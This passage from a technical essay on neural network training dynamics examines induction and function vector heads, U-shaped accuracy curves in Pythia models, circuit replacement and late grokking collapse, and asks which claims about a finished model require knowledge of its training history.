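The runs with brief suppression come closer to testing the effect of history. When Chen and colleagues suppressed the structure, the loss began to fall rapidly at around step 6,000, earlier than in ordinary training. They attribute this to a competing strategy that seems to rely more on the content of distant words than on nearby syntax. Suppressing the structure for 3,000 steps might give that strategy a useful start, and models trained this way had a slightly lower loss at step 100,000. However, the researchers chose 3,000 steps because it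 gave the best loss at that point, which exaggerates the benefit. The advantage was gone by step 300,000.

The longer the suppression lasted, the later and more weakly the structure appeared, and after long enough suppression it no longer rose abruptly. Lifting the penalty just as the competing strategy was taking off produced the worst models. Even models with only brief suppression still differed from ordinary ones in their word probabilities, by more than ordinary runs differed from each other. An early event can therefore leave lasting differences in behavior even when its effect on the loss disappears.

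### A structure that matters mainly at the start

A cleaner way to separate learning from present use is to let a structure form and suppress it afterward. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, did this with ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. Some of its neurons respond much more strongly to one class than to the rest. The selectivity of a neuron is

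(m₁ − m₂) / (m₁ + m₂)

where m₁ is its average response to its favorite class and m₂ its average response to all the others. A neuron that averages 3 for cats and 1 for everything else scores 0.5.

Selective neurons were a puzzle because earlier studies had found that removing them from finished networks did little harm. Ranadive and colleagues found that selectivity in the early and middle layers rose sharply in the first epoch and fell back over the next few. They then trained networks with a penalty on selectivity in those layers. Applying the penalty from the start reduced accuracy throughout training. When the penalty began at epoch 5, after the peak, the networks did almost as well as ordinary ones, and starting it at any point from epoch 1 onward gave similar results.

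This is good evidence that the selective neurons in a finished classifier are partly a vestige and that they helped the network learn, but weaker evidence that they were a scaffold in the strict sense. When the researchers lifted the penalty after the first few epochs, the network recovered over 20 or more epochs, so it could do without the early peak, though it took longer. The mildest penalty made little difference even when applied from the start. Selective neurons were also never the most important in these layers, since removing neurons at random did more damage at every stage of training. Ranadive and colleagues do not know how early selectivity helps.

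Earlier work found that reducing neurons' selectivity could sometimes improve performance, but in the experiments of Ranadive and colleagues, strong suppression from the first epoch clearly hurt it. Saphra therefore oversimplifies when she says in Quanta Magazine that preventing selective neurons during training improves performance. Her example still supports her larger point that a finished model cannot be explained without its history, because nobody could have learned about the early benefit of selectivity from the last checkpoint.

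### Function vector heads and their ancestry

Changes in a single attention head during training can also suggest a history of this kind. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* reports that some induction heads became function vector heads. To identify function vector heads, Yin and Steinhardt shuffled the answers in a prompt so that the examples no longer showed the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average output on intact prompts. If this made the correct answer more probable, the head carried information about the task.

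In seven models from the open Pythia family, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function vector heads around step 16,000. Some heads changed from induction heads to function vector heads, and their induction scores declined as the new role developed. No head changed in the opposite direction, which is part of the reason Yin and Steinhardt conjecture that induction is a stepping stone to the more complex function vector mechanism.

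Some heads perform induction before they become function vector heads, but this order does not prove that the earlier role was necessary. A head may suit both roles because of its position in the network or its starting weights. If induction is also easier to learn, such a head will learn induction first and change later, and the reverse will be rare, even if neither role depends on the other. Yin and Steinhardt acknowledge that their conjecture does not fully explain why some function vector heads never had high induction scores. Those heads might still have depended on induction elsewhere in the model, so testing whether induction was necessary requires an experiment on training.

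Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, ran an experiment close to the one Yin and Steinhardt left for future work. They trained a model with a billion parameters on ordinary text but left out of the loss every token that an induction head could have predicted. Once "Mrs Dalloway" has appeared, for instance, the loss doesn't count the model's prediction of "Dalloway" after the next "Mrs". This excluded 31.7% of the tokens and removed most of the training signal for copying.

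At step 5,000, the model was much worse at copying than an ordinary model, correctly continuing repeated random sequences 13.3% of the time compared with 93.7%. A control that ignored the same number of tokens at random scored 93.5%, so the smaller amount of training signal does not explain the difference. Only one head ever passed a strict threshold for induction-like attention, compared with 12 in the ordinary model.

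The researchers then tested both models on 34 tasks that call for an answer not given in the examples, such as producing "Nairobi" after "Japan: Tokyo, Peru: Lima, Kenya:". Average accuracy was 19.5% with the altered training and 20.6% with ordinary training. In some tasks, though, the right answer does appear among the examples, and a model can copy it. When Şahin and colleagues excluded such cases, the altered model scored 22.1% and the ordinary one 15.1%. The ability emerged at about the same time in both. Function vector heads still formed and still mattered for these tasks.

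Function vector heads therefore do not require a sudden rise of many strong induction heads. They may still depend on induction more weakly, because some induction remained in the experiment and a little may be enough. In a stricter version that also ignored near-repetitions, accuracy with copying excluded fell to 12.8%, but that version discarded more than half the tokens, so the loss of useful training may explain the drop. The main comparison used one run of each kind, although two further seeds and a model with 2.8 billion parameters showed similar trends.

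### A transplanted circuit whose advantage fades

Even when an inherited structure clearly helps, the benefit may not last. *What Survives the Reset* (Fittschen, Messner and colleagues, 2026) studied models with 127 million parameters that had a short first round of training before the main one. Between the rounds, the researchers replaced everything tied to the first vocabulary, so any benefit had to come from the layers between input and output. They measured progress by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among.

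A first round of training on English text lowered perplexity by up to 45%, measured after 10 million words of the main training. Most of this benefit came from an induction circuit made up of the first layer, two heads that attend to the previous word, and four induction heads. When Fittschen and colleagues transplanted the circuit into an otherwise random model, it gave 79% of the full benefit after 30 million words. Transplanting the first layer with six random heads gave 37%. When they instead randomized the circuit and kept everything else from the first round, only 6% of the benefit remained.

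But the advantage shrank as models without a first round formed their own induction circuits, mostly between 15 million and 30 million words. After 300 million words, the difference was about 1%, within the variation between runs. At that point, you could explain how well the models predict text without knowing their histories.

The model's history still explained where the circuit was. In three runs from the same random layers, with new vocabularies and data order, no induction head appeared in the same place in all three. In three runs that inherited a circuit from English, three induction heads appeared in the same place each time, and all of them came from the first round. The two-layer network of Singh and colleagues also kept its second-layer heads when its strategy changed. A model's history can therefore explain why a particular head does induction even when it doesn't explain the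 model's performance.

Not all early differences fade on this schedule. Models given a first round of training on only a million words of natural language were 6 to 13% worse than untreated ones after 100 million words, and nobody has worked out why. A first round on artificial sequences of brackets did not produce an induction circuit but still gave a 3% advantage after 300 million words, though this result comes from a single first-round model. How long a first round's effects last seems to depend on whether ordinary training would soon have produced them too.

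### What a finished model can show on its own

Fittschen and colleagues also built an induction circuit by hand. They measured some statistics of the trained circuit, then wrote new weights with the same general properties into a random model, without copying any of the original weights. The four artificial heads did induction before any training. After training on 30 million words, the model's perplexity was 70.5, compared with 70.9 for one with the complete first round and 88.4 for one with neither.

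The artificial circuit supports an obvious objection to Saphra's view, because it did the same work as the trained one without any history of selection. Two networks with identical weights give the same outputs, however those weights were produced. What a component does now must therefore depend only on the finished network, and we should be able to discover it by experimenting on that network.

Saphra concedes much of this. She writes in The Gradient that "not all claims require any observation of the training process", and notes that people knew that eyes see and hearts pump blood long before they knew about evolution. She writes that we can likewise learn from a finished model that a neuron responds to some property of the text, or that the model still holds a certain kind of information. She also accepts that watching a model train is not enough for causal claims, which require interventions.

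Her warning about removal experiments still holds after the concession, but a better experiment on the finished model can also correct a misleading result. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, removing induction heads at first seemed to damage in-context learning. Yin and Steinhardt noticed that some of the heads they had removed also scored highly as function vector heads, so they repeated the experiment on the same models and spared those heads. In models with over a billion parameters, removing the other induction heads did little more harm than removing random heads.

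The same method would work for the invented heads A and B, since switching off both reveals that neither is needed. But it is hard to know which heads to test together. A model with 144 heads, such as the standard BERT, has 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three. A training record showing that B developed shortly after A, and in step with it, would suggest testing the two together. History is therefore often useful evidence for claims about present function, but it is never part of what those claims mean.

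### Which claims need history

The claim that a structure arose because it lowered the loss is about the past, and the final weights can be consistent with more than one past. Fittschen and colleagues had models with working induction circuits and nearly equal perplexity, but gradient descent had built one circuit and researchers had written the other. We can tell which is which only from a record of how each circuit was made. Even a complete set of checkpoints may not be enough to establish why a circuit formed, as the work on syntax shows. That takes experiments while the circuit is forming, or new training runs in which the researcher changes the conditions.

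A claim about maintenance is different because it concerns what training does to the structure now. Testing it requires the current weights, the training data and the objective, but no earlier checkpoints. Birds lose their egg markings on islands without parasites, and a researcher could run a similar test on a model. If training maintains an induction head because text repeats itself, the head should weaken when training continues from the last checkpoint with weight decay but without counting errors on repeated text, which Şahin and colleagues excluded from the start of training. If the head stays strong, either training maintains it for some other reason or the decay has not had time to work.

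The claim that a structure will persist is about future training, not history. The past can affect future training only through the current state of the run, which includes the weights and any running averages of recent gradients that the training method keeps. Two runs in the same state will develop identically if they then receive the same data, settings and random choices, whatever happened before. Earlier checkpoints can still help with a forecast, for instance by showing that a head has been weakening for some time.

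Applying Saphra's terms requires knowledge of a model's training history, because they describe how a structure came to be in the model. Removing the selective neurons from a finished image classifier can show that they contribute little to its answers. Calling them a vestige also means that they once contributed more, which Ranadive and colleagues could learn only by examining the first epochs.

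## Whether a performance curve shows what training favors

A curve of test scores over training is the easiest record of a model's history to obtain, and the four views imply different readings of it. If training keeps the more efficient solution, or the one that suits the amount of data, a falling score suggests that training has begun to favor a different solution. If circuits share parts and develop at different speeds, a score can fall and recover even though what training favors hasn't changed. A flat curve is also ambiguous, because a model's score can stay the same while the mechanism behind it changes.

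A U-shaped curve over training shows one model's performance as it learns, while the U-shaped curves in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) compare finished models of different sizes.

### A dip below chance while the loss improves

Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, studied a U-shaped accuracy curve in the open Pythia language models. In their test, a model reads the start of a sentence in which one of two names comes up twice. After "Mary and John went to the store, and John gave a drink to", for example, the right answer is "Mary", because that name has appeared only once. They compared only the logits of the two names, so guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy started near 50%, fell well below it, and ended close to 100%.

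| Model | Lowest accuracy | Training step (of 143,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 31.7% | 2,000 |
| Pythia 410M | 29.3% | 2,000 |
| Pythia 1B | 36.3% | 1,000 |

Meanwhile, the models got better at predicting text in general. The 160M model's average loss on a fixed sample of text fell from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 3.14 at step 2,000 and 2.68 at step 10,000.

Accuracy also fell below 50% in all nine further 160M runs, which differed in their random seed, data order or starting weights, with minimums from 14.7% to 36.3%. The dip also appeared on 34 hand-written sentences with more varied wording than the test's stock sentences, where the 160M model got only 2.9% right at its low point.

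The model rarely answered "John", even when it scored below chance. At the low point, the 160M model gave the repeated name an average probability of 2.4% and the correct name 1.2%, and on almost 99% of prompts its top prediction was some other word. With both probabilities this low, the curve could fall even while the correct name became more likely. Suppose the model had given "Mary" 0.5% and "John" 0.4% at step 1,000, and 1.2% and 2.4% at step 2,000. The probability of the right answer would have more than doubled, and the loss on this word would have fallen from 5.3 to 4.4. But the two-choice score would have gone from right to wrong, because the probability of the wrong name grew faster.

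### Copying heads and a late suppressor

To find out what favored the repeated name, Dahiya and Blondin looked for attention heads that made the answer worse. They found 21 among the 160M model's 144 heads. At the low point, they replaced the output of these heads with its average over sentences in which no name repeats. This raised the correct name's logit relative to the repeated name's by 0.80. The same procedure raised it by 0.29 in the 410M model and 0.38 in the 1B model.

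A second experiment showed that the heads copy names. The researchers left the sentence unchanged but replaced the heads' input at the first "John" with information about a different name. The heads then raised the logit of that name, and raised the logit of "John" less than before.

In the finished model, other heads counteract the repeated name. Dahiya and Blondin picked the head whose removal most weakened the correct preference at the last checkpoint, then traced it back through training. In the 160M model, this head developed just as accuracy recovered.

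| Training step | Attention to the second "John" | Direct effect on the logit of "John" |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.1% | −0.02 |
| 2,000 (lowest accuracy) | 0.9% | −0.03 |
| 3,000 | 84.9% | −1.34 |
| 5,000 | 69.2% | −4.59 |
| 143,000 | 93.4% | −6.22 |

The match in timing could be a coincidence, so they copied the head's final weights into the model from step 2,000 and changed nothing else. The correct name's lead went from −0.75 to +0.85, and accuracy rose from 31.7% to 68.7%. Copying this one head produced 35% of the total improvement between the low point and the end of training. The share was 68% in the 410M model and 41% in the 1B model. Transplanting eight randomly chosen heads produced at most 11%.

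At step 2,000, the head also still had to learn what to attend to and what to write. Multiplying its output by 16 raised accuracy only to 36.3%, so weak output alone did not explain the low accuracy.

The clearest sign of a change inside the model comes from the second mention of the repeated name. Dahiya and Blondin replaced the model's internal state at that word, across three early layers, with the state from a sentence that has a third name there. At the low point, this improved the correct name's margin by 0.95, enough to turn its average deficit into a lead. In the finished model, the same replacement reduced the margin by 4.12 and eliminated the lead. Random numbers of the same overall size had nearly the same effects, +0.92 and −4.13, so the effects came from damaging the original information. Replacing the state at the first mention helped at both times.

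The suppressing head probably explains the reversal. Once it attends to the second mention, the information there determines which name it suppresses. Before then, losing that information removes nothing useful for this task and weakens the model's tendency to predict "John".

### What training favored during the dip

The training objective never changed, so the curve does not show that training first favored the repeated name and then disfavored it. Whenever a sentence like this appeared in the training text, the loss rewarded the name that actually came next, at step 1,000 as much as at step 100,000. The model went wrong because a mechanism that pushes toward repeated names matured before the one that corrects it.

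Copying names is probably useful elsewhere, since a person mentioned once in a text is likely to be mentioned again. In Sober's terms, training would then have selected *for* copying, and there would only have been selection *of* the wrong answers that copying produces in the few sentences where it misleads. This is still a conjecture for Pythia. A researcher could test it by disabling the copying heads at step 2,000 and checking whether the loss on ordinary text rises.

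Dahiya and Blondin showed that such a conflict is enough to produce a dip. They trained tiny transformers on sequences of three symbols. In 90 to 98% of the sequences, the answer was the last symbol. In the rest, the first and last symbols were the same and the answer was the middle one. Training rewarded correct answers on the rarer sequences from the beginning, but accuracy on them fell below chance in all ten runs because the common rule gives the wrong answer there.

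The researchers also varied how often training rewarded the right name. They trained small language models on Wikipedia text mixed with different proportions of sentences like those in the test, then tested the models on names that did not appear in the added sentences.

| Share of test-like sentences | Lowest accuracy during the dip | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | No recovery | 28.3% |
| 5% | 45.7% | 90.3% |
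| 15% | 46.7% | 91.0% |
| 30% | No dip seen | 75.7% |

These runs are better evidence of what training favors than the Pythia curves, because the reward differed between runs and the dip changed with it. With no such sentences, the model kept preferring the repeated name to the end of training. With 30%, it was already above 50% at the first evaluation after the start, though a very short dip could have begun and ended before then.

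The reason Pythia learns copying first is still unknown. Suppression may be useless until the model has learned to copy, in which case the task determines the order. Or the order may reflect how often each skill helps in the training text.

Dips also occur elsewhere. On a test of factual recall with a competing fact in the prompt, accuracy fell from 56.7% to 8.3% and then rose to 91.7%. A head that later suppressed the competing answer was almost inactive during the fall. But a model can go through the same kind of internal reversal without a dip. In one test, a model reads that a war began in 1723 and has to complete the year it ended, which should be later. At step 1,000, the 410M model scored 55.3%, already above chance, so its score did not reveal the reversal. Replacing its internal state at the starting year slightly improved the score at that step but greatly lowered it at the end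 of training.

### What happens to the copying heads afterwards

The accuracy curve would have recovered whether the copying heads kept copying at full strength while the suppressor counteracted them, became inactive, or started doing something else.

Dahiya and Blondin replaced the copying heads' output again at later checkpoints. This helped much less, and no longer consistently, so the heads had mostly stopped doing harm. In the released 160M model, the heads as a set eventually became useful, and replacing their output made the answer worse. A second 160M model, with more frequent checkpoints, took a different course later in training, so the switch from harmful to useful is not a general rule.

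Removing the suppressing head from the finished models also does not bring the dip back. Accuracy stays at 78% in the 160M model, 90% in the 410M model and 99% in the 1B model. If the copying heads still had as strong an effect as before and only this head counteracted them, accuracy should have dropped below 50%.

The result is weaker than it looks because other heads also suppress the repeated name. A separate search in the released 160M model found 14 such heads, so the others may be enough to suppress whatever copying remains. Some heads also learn to promote the correct name directly. In the 410M model, transplanting eight of these along with the suppressing head raised the share of the improvement recovered from 68% to 88%. A stricter test of whether copying persists would remove all the suppressing heads at once and check whether the model again prefers the repeated name.

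### U-shaped curves in grammar tests

Linguists knew about U-shaped learning long before language models existed. Many children say "went", switch to "goed" after learning the regular past tense, and later return to "went". The usual explanation is that they overextend a rule that works for most verbs, so the error comes from something they have learned, much as the copying heads' error does.

Liu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *ZhoBLiMP*, found U-shaped curves in at least four of 15 areas of Chinese grammar. They trained models with 14 million to 1.4 billion parameters on Chinese books and tested them on pairs of sentences, one acceptable and one not. A model gets a pair right if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher average log-probability per token. The published curves average 15 models of five sizes, so they show that the pattern is common but not how deep the dip is in any one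 model.

One dip occurred on a test with pairs like "That man will do what?" and "Any man will do what?" The second is unacceptable because this kind of question does not license "any". Over the first million tokens, a 410M model came to assign "any man" a higher probability than "that man", while the rest of the sentence was about equally probable after either, so the model's score fell. Between 10 million and 100 million tokens, "that man" became the more probable phrase, and at around 100 million the rest of the question also became more probable after "that man" than after "any man".

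Liu and colleagues speculate that models first learn which words go together within a phrase, and only later dependencies that span a sentence. Their breakdown suggests that part of the recovery doesn't come from learning grammar either. These models read from left to right, so they assign a probability to "any man" before they reach the question that makes it wrong. A new preference for "that man" can therefore raise the score without any knowledge of the rule. Only the later change in how probable the question is after each opening could reflect that knowledge.

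The first half of their explanation has good support in English. An n-gram model predicts each word from the n − 1 words before it, so a 1-gram model uses only how common a word is. *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* (Chang, Tu and Bergen, 2023) compared five training runs of a 124M language model with n-gram models. The language model's predictions were closest to those of the 1-gram model at about step 1,000, and then to those of the 2-gram, 3-gram, 4-gram and 5-gram models in turn. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) found the same progression in over 1,400 checkpoints, including some from two non-transformer architectures. Predictions moved away from shorter word patterns as they moved toward longer ones.

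A progression like this can easily produce dips in performance. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model that has learned only which word tends to follow "cabinet" will favor "is" over the correct "are". Its loss on most text is lower than when it used only word frequencies, but it may now give the wrong verb in this sentence a higher probability.

Chang and colleagues found many such reversals in the predictions of single words. The loss on some words rose for long stretches while the average loss fell smoothly, although the mix of training data stayed the same. The reversals were not noise, because the curve for a given word in one run was typically closer to its own curve in another run than to the curves of 99.9% of other words. A dip is therefore hard to attribute to the particular text the model had just been trained on. Connecting the dips in the Chinese tests to n-grams would still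 require analyzing the same models on the same sentences.

Other curves are less informative about what training favors. In *Inverse Scaling* (2023), scores on a test of logical inference changed direction several times in a single run. This may be because one answer was correct much more often than the other, so a slight shift in the model's overall tendency to choose that answer changed its responses to many items at once.

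A fall without a recovery is no easier to interpret. *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models* (2026) reports that a 124M model's accuracy on one English test of reflexive pronouns rose early, then gradually declined to well below 50%. The model may have lost what it had learned, or a stronger preference may have come to outweigh what it had learned. *Emergent inabilities?* (2023) found that scores fell during training on Memo Trap, a test in which the model is told to give a familiar saying an unfamiliar ending. Training on text presumably favors knowing the saying, but it need not disfavor the ability to follow the instruction. The model may still have that ability but give the familiar ending because it remembers the saying better.

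### A steady score and a changing circuit

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, BERT's grammar score jumped soon after syntactic attention structure appeared, so the curve at least showed when an internal change happened. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) describes large internal changes that have almost no visible effect on the curve. The study examined subject-verb agreement in ten training runs of Pythia 410M and one of Pythia 1B. The models had to choose the right verb after openings such as "The guard near the doctors", where the nearest noun can be misleading.

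The models learned this within the first 2% of training. At step 512 they always preferred the singular verb, which scored 0% because a model had to get both the singular and the plural version of a sentence right. The same behavior would have scored 50% if each sentence had been marked separately. Median accuracy in the 410M runs was 96.9% by step 2,000 and 91.7% at the end of training. The 1B model's accuracy fell from 99.0% to 94.8%.

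Even this slight decline depends on the measure. Yao and colleagues' "agreement gap", the average log-ratio of the right verb's probability to the wrong verb's, rose from 3.21 to 3.48 in the 1B model over the same period. The model favored the right verb more strongly on average but made a few more errors, all in sentences where the other noun differed in number from the subject.

To measure the circuit, they ranked neurons by how much each seemed to support the right verb, then tested the top-ranked ones together in two ways. In the first test, they replaced the neurons' activity with its average and recorded how much of the gap disappeared. In the second, they swapped in the activity from the matching sentence with the opposite grammatical number and recorded how far the preference moved toward the other verb. The table gives the smallest number of neurons at the subject noun that produced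 at least half the maximum effect in both tests.

| Training step | Pythia 1B | Pythia 410M, median of ten runs | Pythia 410M, range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 555 | 473 | 345–766 |
| 8,000 | 42 | 51 | 29–349 |
| 18,000 | 21 | 20 | 14–178 |
| 143,000 | 31 | 22 | 6–255 |

The circuit shrank mainly by concentrating in a subset of its existing neurons. All 21 neurons in the 1B model's circuit at step 18,000 were among the 42 at step 8,000, and 18 of them remained at the end. The exact counts depend on the threshold. With a threshold of 70%, the 1B model's count rose again at the last checkpoint, perhaps because neurons elsewhere in the sentence had taken over part of the computation.

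The attention heads that carry the subject's number to the verb changed more thoroughly. The next table shows how much of the 1B model's preference each head controls, based on the lower of the head's results on the two tests.

| Head in Pythia 1B | Step 2,000 | Step 8,000 | Step 18,000 | Step 143,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 15, head 7 | 49% | 43% | 25% | 4% |
| Layer 15, head 2 | 31% | 18% | 15% | 14% |
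| Layer 13, head 7 | Under 4% | 22% | 41% | 67% |

When the route changed, many of the neurons that had worked through head 7 in layer 15 came to work through head 7 in layer 13. In the 410M runs, the leading head at the end of training differed from the one at step 2,000 in six cases out of ten, and the set of top three heads differed in every case.

One of the 410M runs shows especially clearly that performance can stay flat while the neurons responsible for it change. Its loss spiked around step 83,000, but its ability to make verbs agree was unharmed. Twelve neurons accounted for most of that ability at step 50,000, and none of them was among the 30 that did so at the end. In another run, a spike around step 123,000 damaged agreement itself, and the model relearned it with 255 neurons, almost all of them different from the ones it had used before.

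A single internal measurement can be as uninformative as the score. Dahiya and Blondin also tested agreement in Pythia by replacing the model's state at the misleading noun. The effect was small and nearly constant from step 256 to the end of training, so they reasonably treated agreement as a case without a reversal. But their experiment probed only one word of the sentence, and most of the reorganization that Yao and colleagues found was at other positions.

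The shrinking circuit fits the idea that training keeps the more efficient of two solutions, and Yao and colleagues note the resemblance to grokking without claiming to explain it. But efficiency in Varma and colleagues' sense depends on the size of the weights, and a circuit with fewer neurons does not necessarily have smaller weights. Yao and colleagues suggest instead that the early, diffuse circuit served as a scaffold for the later one. This remains a hypothesis, because no one has tested whether the later circuit forms without the early one.

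### Replacement, masking and change of role

A performance curve can refute a prediction that a behavior will last, and repeated runs can show whether a reversal is a regular part of training. Researchers can also use the curve to choose which checkpoints to examine. But the curve cannot show whether an earlier mechanism was *replaced*, was *masked*, or *changed role*. A replaced mechanism no longer works, and another performs its function. A masked mechanism still works, but another mechanism keeps it from influencing the answer. When a mechanism changes role, its components take on a different function, as when induction heads become function vector heads.

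Disabling parts of the later model can separate these possibilities, provided the researcher disables both the newer mechanism and the older one.

| Fate of the older mechanism | Disable the newer mechanism | Disable the older components |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced | The old behavior does not return | Little changes |
| Masked | The old behavior returns | Any remaining interference stops |
| Changed role | The old behavior does not return | The new function suffers |

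The original agreement circuit in Pythia 1B appears to have been replaced during training. When Yao and colleagues disabled head 7 of layer 13 in the finished model, the agreement gap fell from 3.48 to 1.15. At step 2,000, the model had a gap of 3.21 with almost no contribution from that head. If the original circuit had only been masked, it should have restored most of the gap after the head was disabled, but it restored at most a third.

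A head that has been replaced in one task may still be useful. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* found that, of all the heads that did induction either when copying first appeared or at the end of training, only about a third did it at both times. Disabling groups of the early heads late in training showed that those that had come to attend mainly to the first token no longer mattered for copying, while those that had come to detect repeated items still did, because the copying circuit relies on that step. Their attention patterns alone would have suggested that both groups had left the circuit.

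The copying heads in the released 160M model seem to have changed role, since disabling them first improved performance and later reduced it. But a component's effect can change sign either because the component computes something new or because other parts of the model have begun to use the same output differently. Disabling the component can't distinguish these cases, because the result is the same in both.

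Swapping weights between checkpoints can show whether the copying heads changed or the rest of the model did. A researcher could put the heads' weights from step 2,000 into the finished model. If the heads still helped there, the rest of the model must have changed, and if they hurt, the heads themselves had learned to do something different. Singh and colleagues used such swaps to trace the switch between strategies to the first layer of their small network, and the transplanted suppressor shows that the method also works in language models.

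## Whether a structure present at the last checkpoint will last

Swapping weights between checkpoints can show how a mechanism changed during training, but only up to the last checkpoint. Most runs end when the computing budget runs out, whether or not the network has stopped changing, so a structure found at the end may have settled or may be about to fade.

### A record that stops too early

An early study of the Omniglot task stopped training at step 500,000, when in-context learning was still present. This showed only that in-context learning lasts at least that long. Statisticians call such an observation censored, as when a medical trial ends while some patients are still alive and researchers don't know how much longer they will live. Runs a hundred times as long showed in-context learning fading.

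Repeating a short training run does not show whether a structure will last, because networks trained on the same task often change at about the same point. If an ability fades near step 2 million in every run, a hundred runs that stop at step 500,000 will all show it intact. In a clinical trial, by contrast, patients die at different times, so the early deaths give some information about the risk to everyone else.

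A network can also look more stable at the end of a run than it is. Many runs gradually lower the learning rate toward zero, so each step is small and the last checkpoints differ little from one another.

### A collapse long after grokking

Researchers usually stop a grokking experiment soon after the test score rises. In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, Prakash and Martin (2026) kept training for up to 10 million steps on two tasks. In the first, a small network without weight decay learned to recognize handwritten digits from 1,000 images. Its accuracy on new images peaked at around step 1 million, then fell to about 50%. In the second, a one-layer transformer learned addition modulo 113, and its average test accuracy fell from 97% to 68%. Both networks still got every training example right.

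Prakash and Martin call this anti-grokking. The drop in accuracy is large, but it isn't the return to chance they describe, since guessing would score 10% on the digits and under 1% on addition. It happened while training continued on the original data, whereas ungrokking requires a smaller dataset.

Part of the general solution to the addition task survived the collapse. At the peak, three frequencies accounted for 89% of the variation in how the network represented the numbers. After the collapse they accounted for only 12%, but they were still the three strongest. The correct answer also still had the highest average logit across all possible sums. Prakash and Martin interpret the collapse as forgetting, but interference from other parts of the network may instead have masked the general circuit. One could test this by keeping only the three frequencies in the collapsed network's output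 and checking whether accuracy recovers.

On the digits, a weight decay of 0.01 largely prevented the collapse. Test accuracy fell slightly, then stayed near its peak for a long time. This decay is strong over a long run because, at the learning rate in these experiments, it halves a weight that the gradient does not support about every 139,000 steps, or 72 times in 10 million steps. The experiments include this comparison only for the digits.

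The rounding error that Barron and colleagues corrected can also make accuracy collapse without weight decay. It cannot explain the collapse on digits, because that network trained on squared error, which does not use the faulty calculation, but other instabilities could. *Delayed Robustness Is Not Grokking* (2026) examines a different late change, in which image classifiers seem to become resistant to deliberately misleading inputs long after they have learned their training data. It attributes the effect mainly to weak attacks and unstable training, and the effect tended to disappear with stronger attacks and more stable methods. I would want to see the collapse on digits with another optimizer before concluding that training favored it.

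### A warning sign in the weights

Prakash and Martin also looked for a sign of the collapse that requires no test data. They randomly shuffle all the entries in a layer's weight matrix, which destroys any pattern in their arrangement but keeps their values. They then calculate the eigenvalues of the shuffled matrix multiplied by its own transpose and divided by N, its number of rows. These numbers measure how strongly the layer stretches its input in different directions. For a large matrix with N rows, M columns and random entries of variance σ², they should stay below about

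σ²(1 + √(M/N))²

For a 200-by-200 layer with a variance of 1, the limit is 4. Just before the collapse on digits, one eigenvalue in such a layer was about 6.3. Prakash and Martin call an eigenvalue clearly above the limit a correlation trap.

A few very large weights are enough to cause a trap, because shuffling moves them without shrinking them. After the collapse, one weight in the first layer of the digit network was about −14.8. Weight decay may have helped partly because it subtracts the most from the largest weights.

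Neither network had any traps before or at its peak test accuracy. By the end, the first layer of the digit network averaged 7.5 traps and the layers of the addition network averaged 4.9. Earlier work makes traps look less secure as a sign. Prakash and Martin (2025), in *Grokking and Generalization Collapse*, studied only the digits and relied mainly on another measure, an exponent that describes how the largest eigenvalues are distributed. That exponent fell below 2 during the collapse on digits but rose from about 2.0 to 3.9 on addition, and the later paper treats it as secondary.

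In *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory*, Prakash and Martin (2026) repeated the digit experiment ten times and added a third task, in which a GPT-2-style model learned to combine facts. Traps again multiplied as test accuracy fell, and suppressing them improved generalization more than a comparable change to the largest weights did. But some traps had no effect on behavior, and others supported correct predictions. The researchers also found traps in OpenAI's open models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, but have not tested whether they do any harm there. A trap is therefore a reason to examine a checkpoint more closely, but is not yet enough to predict that the checkpoint will get worse.

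### Weight decay that erases the solution

Stronger weight decay can destroy a general solution instead of protecting it. In *To Grok or Not to Grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) trained a two-layer network on half of the addition table modulo 97, after replacing 35% of the training answers with random ones. With a decay strength of 15, the network did not fit the wrong answers and got all the test entries right. With a strength of 20, it also reached 100% on the test entries, but then its weights shrank toward zero and its accuracy fell to chance on both training and test entries. At their learning rate of 0.01, a decay of 20 removes a fifth of every weight at each step, so the gradient updates must constantly replace what decay removes to maintain the solution.

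Varma and colleagues predicted that the strength of weight decay would not affect which of two working circuits survives. Their comparison does not include a network with neither circuit, and strong enough weight decay can make the penalty on each circuit larger than the reduction in loss it provides.

Besides the penalty, the collapse depended on the optimizer, the activation function and the loss. It occurred only with optimizers that rescale the gradient for each weight, such as Adam, and not with plain gradient descent. It also did not occur with a more common activation function (ReLU) or with the usual loss for classification. Doshi and colleagues suggest, only as a heuristic, that the gradient near the general solution depends on a higher power of the weights, so as the weights shrink, the gradient shrinks faster. Whether a solution lasts can therefore depend on details of the training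 method that a phrase like "training selected it" leaves out.

### The last one percent of a language model's training

The question is more practical for language models, because their training often ends with a short phase on different data. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) examines ten checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B, an open model trained on about 4 trillion tokens. Eight came from the main phase of training. The other two each came after a final phase of about 51 billion tokens, in which the model trained on curated text while the learning rate fell.

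For each example of a task, Li and Subramani ranked the model's 272 attention heads and feed-forward blocks by estimated importance and listed the top tenth. Components that appeared in at least 95% of these lists formed the task's shared circuit. Reuse is the average share of a list that the shared circuit covers. For instance, if the shared circuit has 9 components and all of them appear in every list of 27, reuse is 33%.

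Reuse was highest in the first 32 billion tokens, at 44 to 67% depending on the task. It then declined, mostly between 76 billion and 399 billion tokens. For the rest of the main phase it was 19 to 26% on a test of choosing between two names, like the one with Mary and John, and at most 19% on the other tasks.

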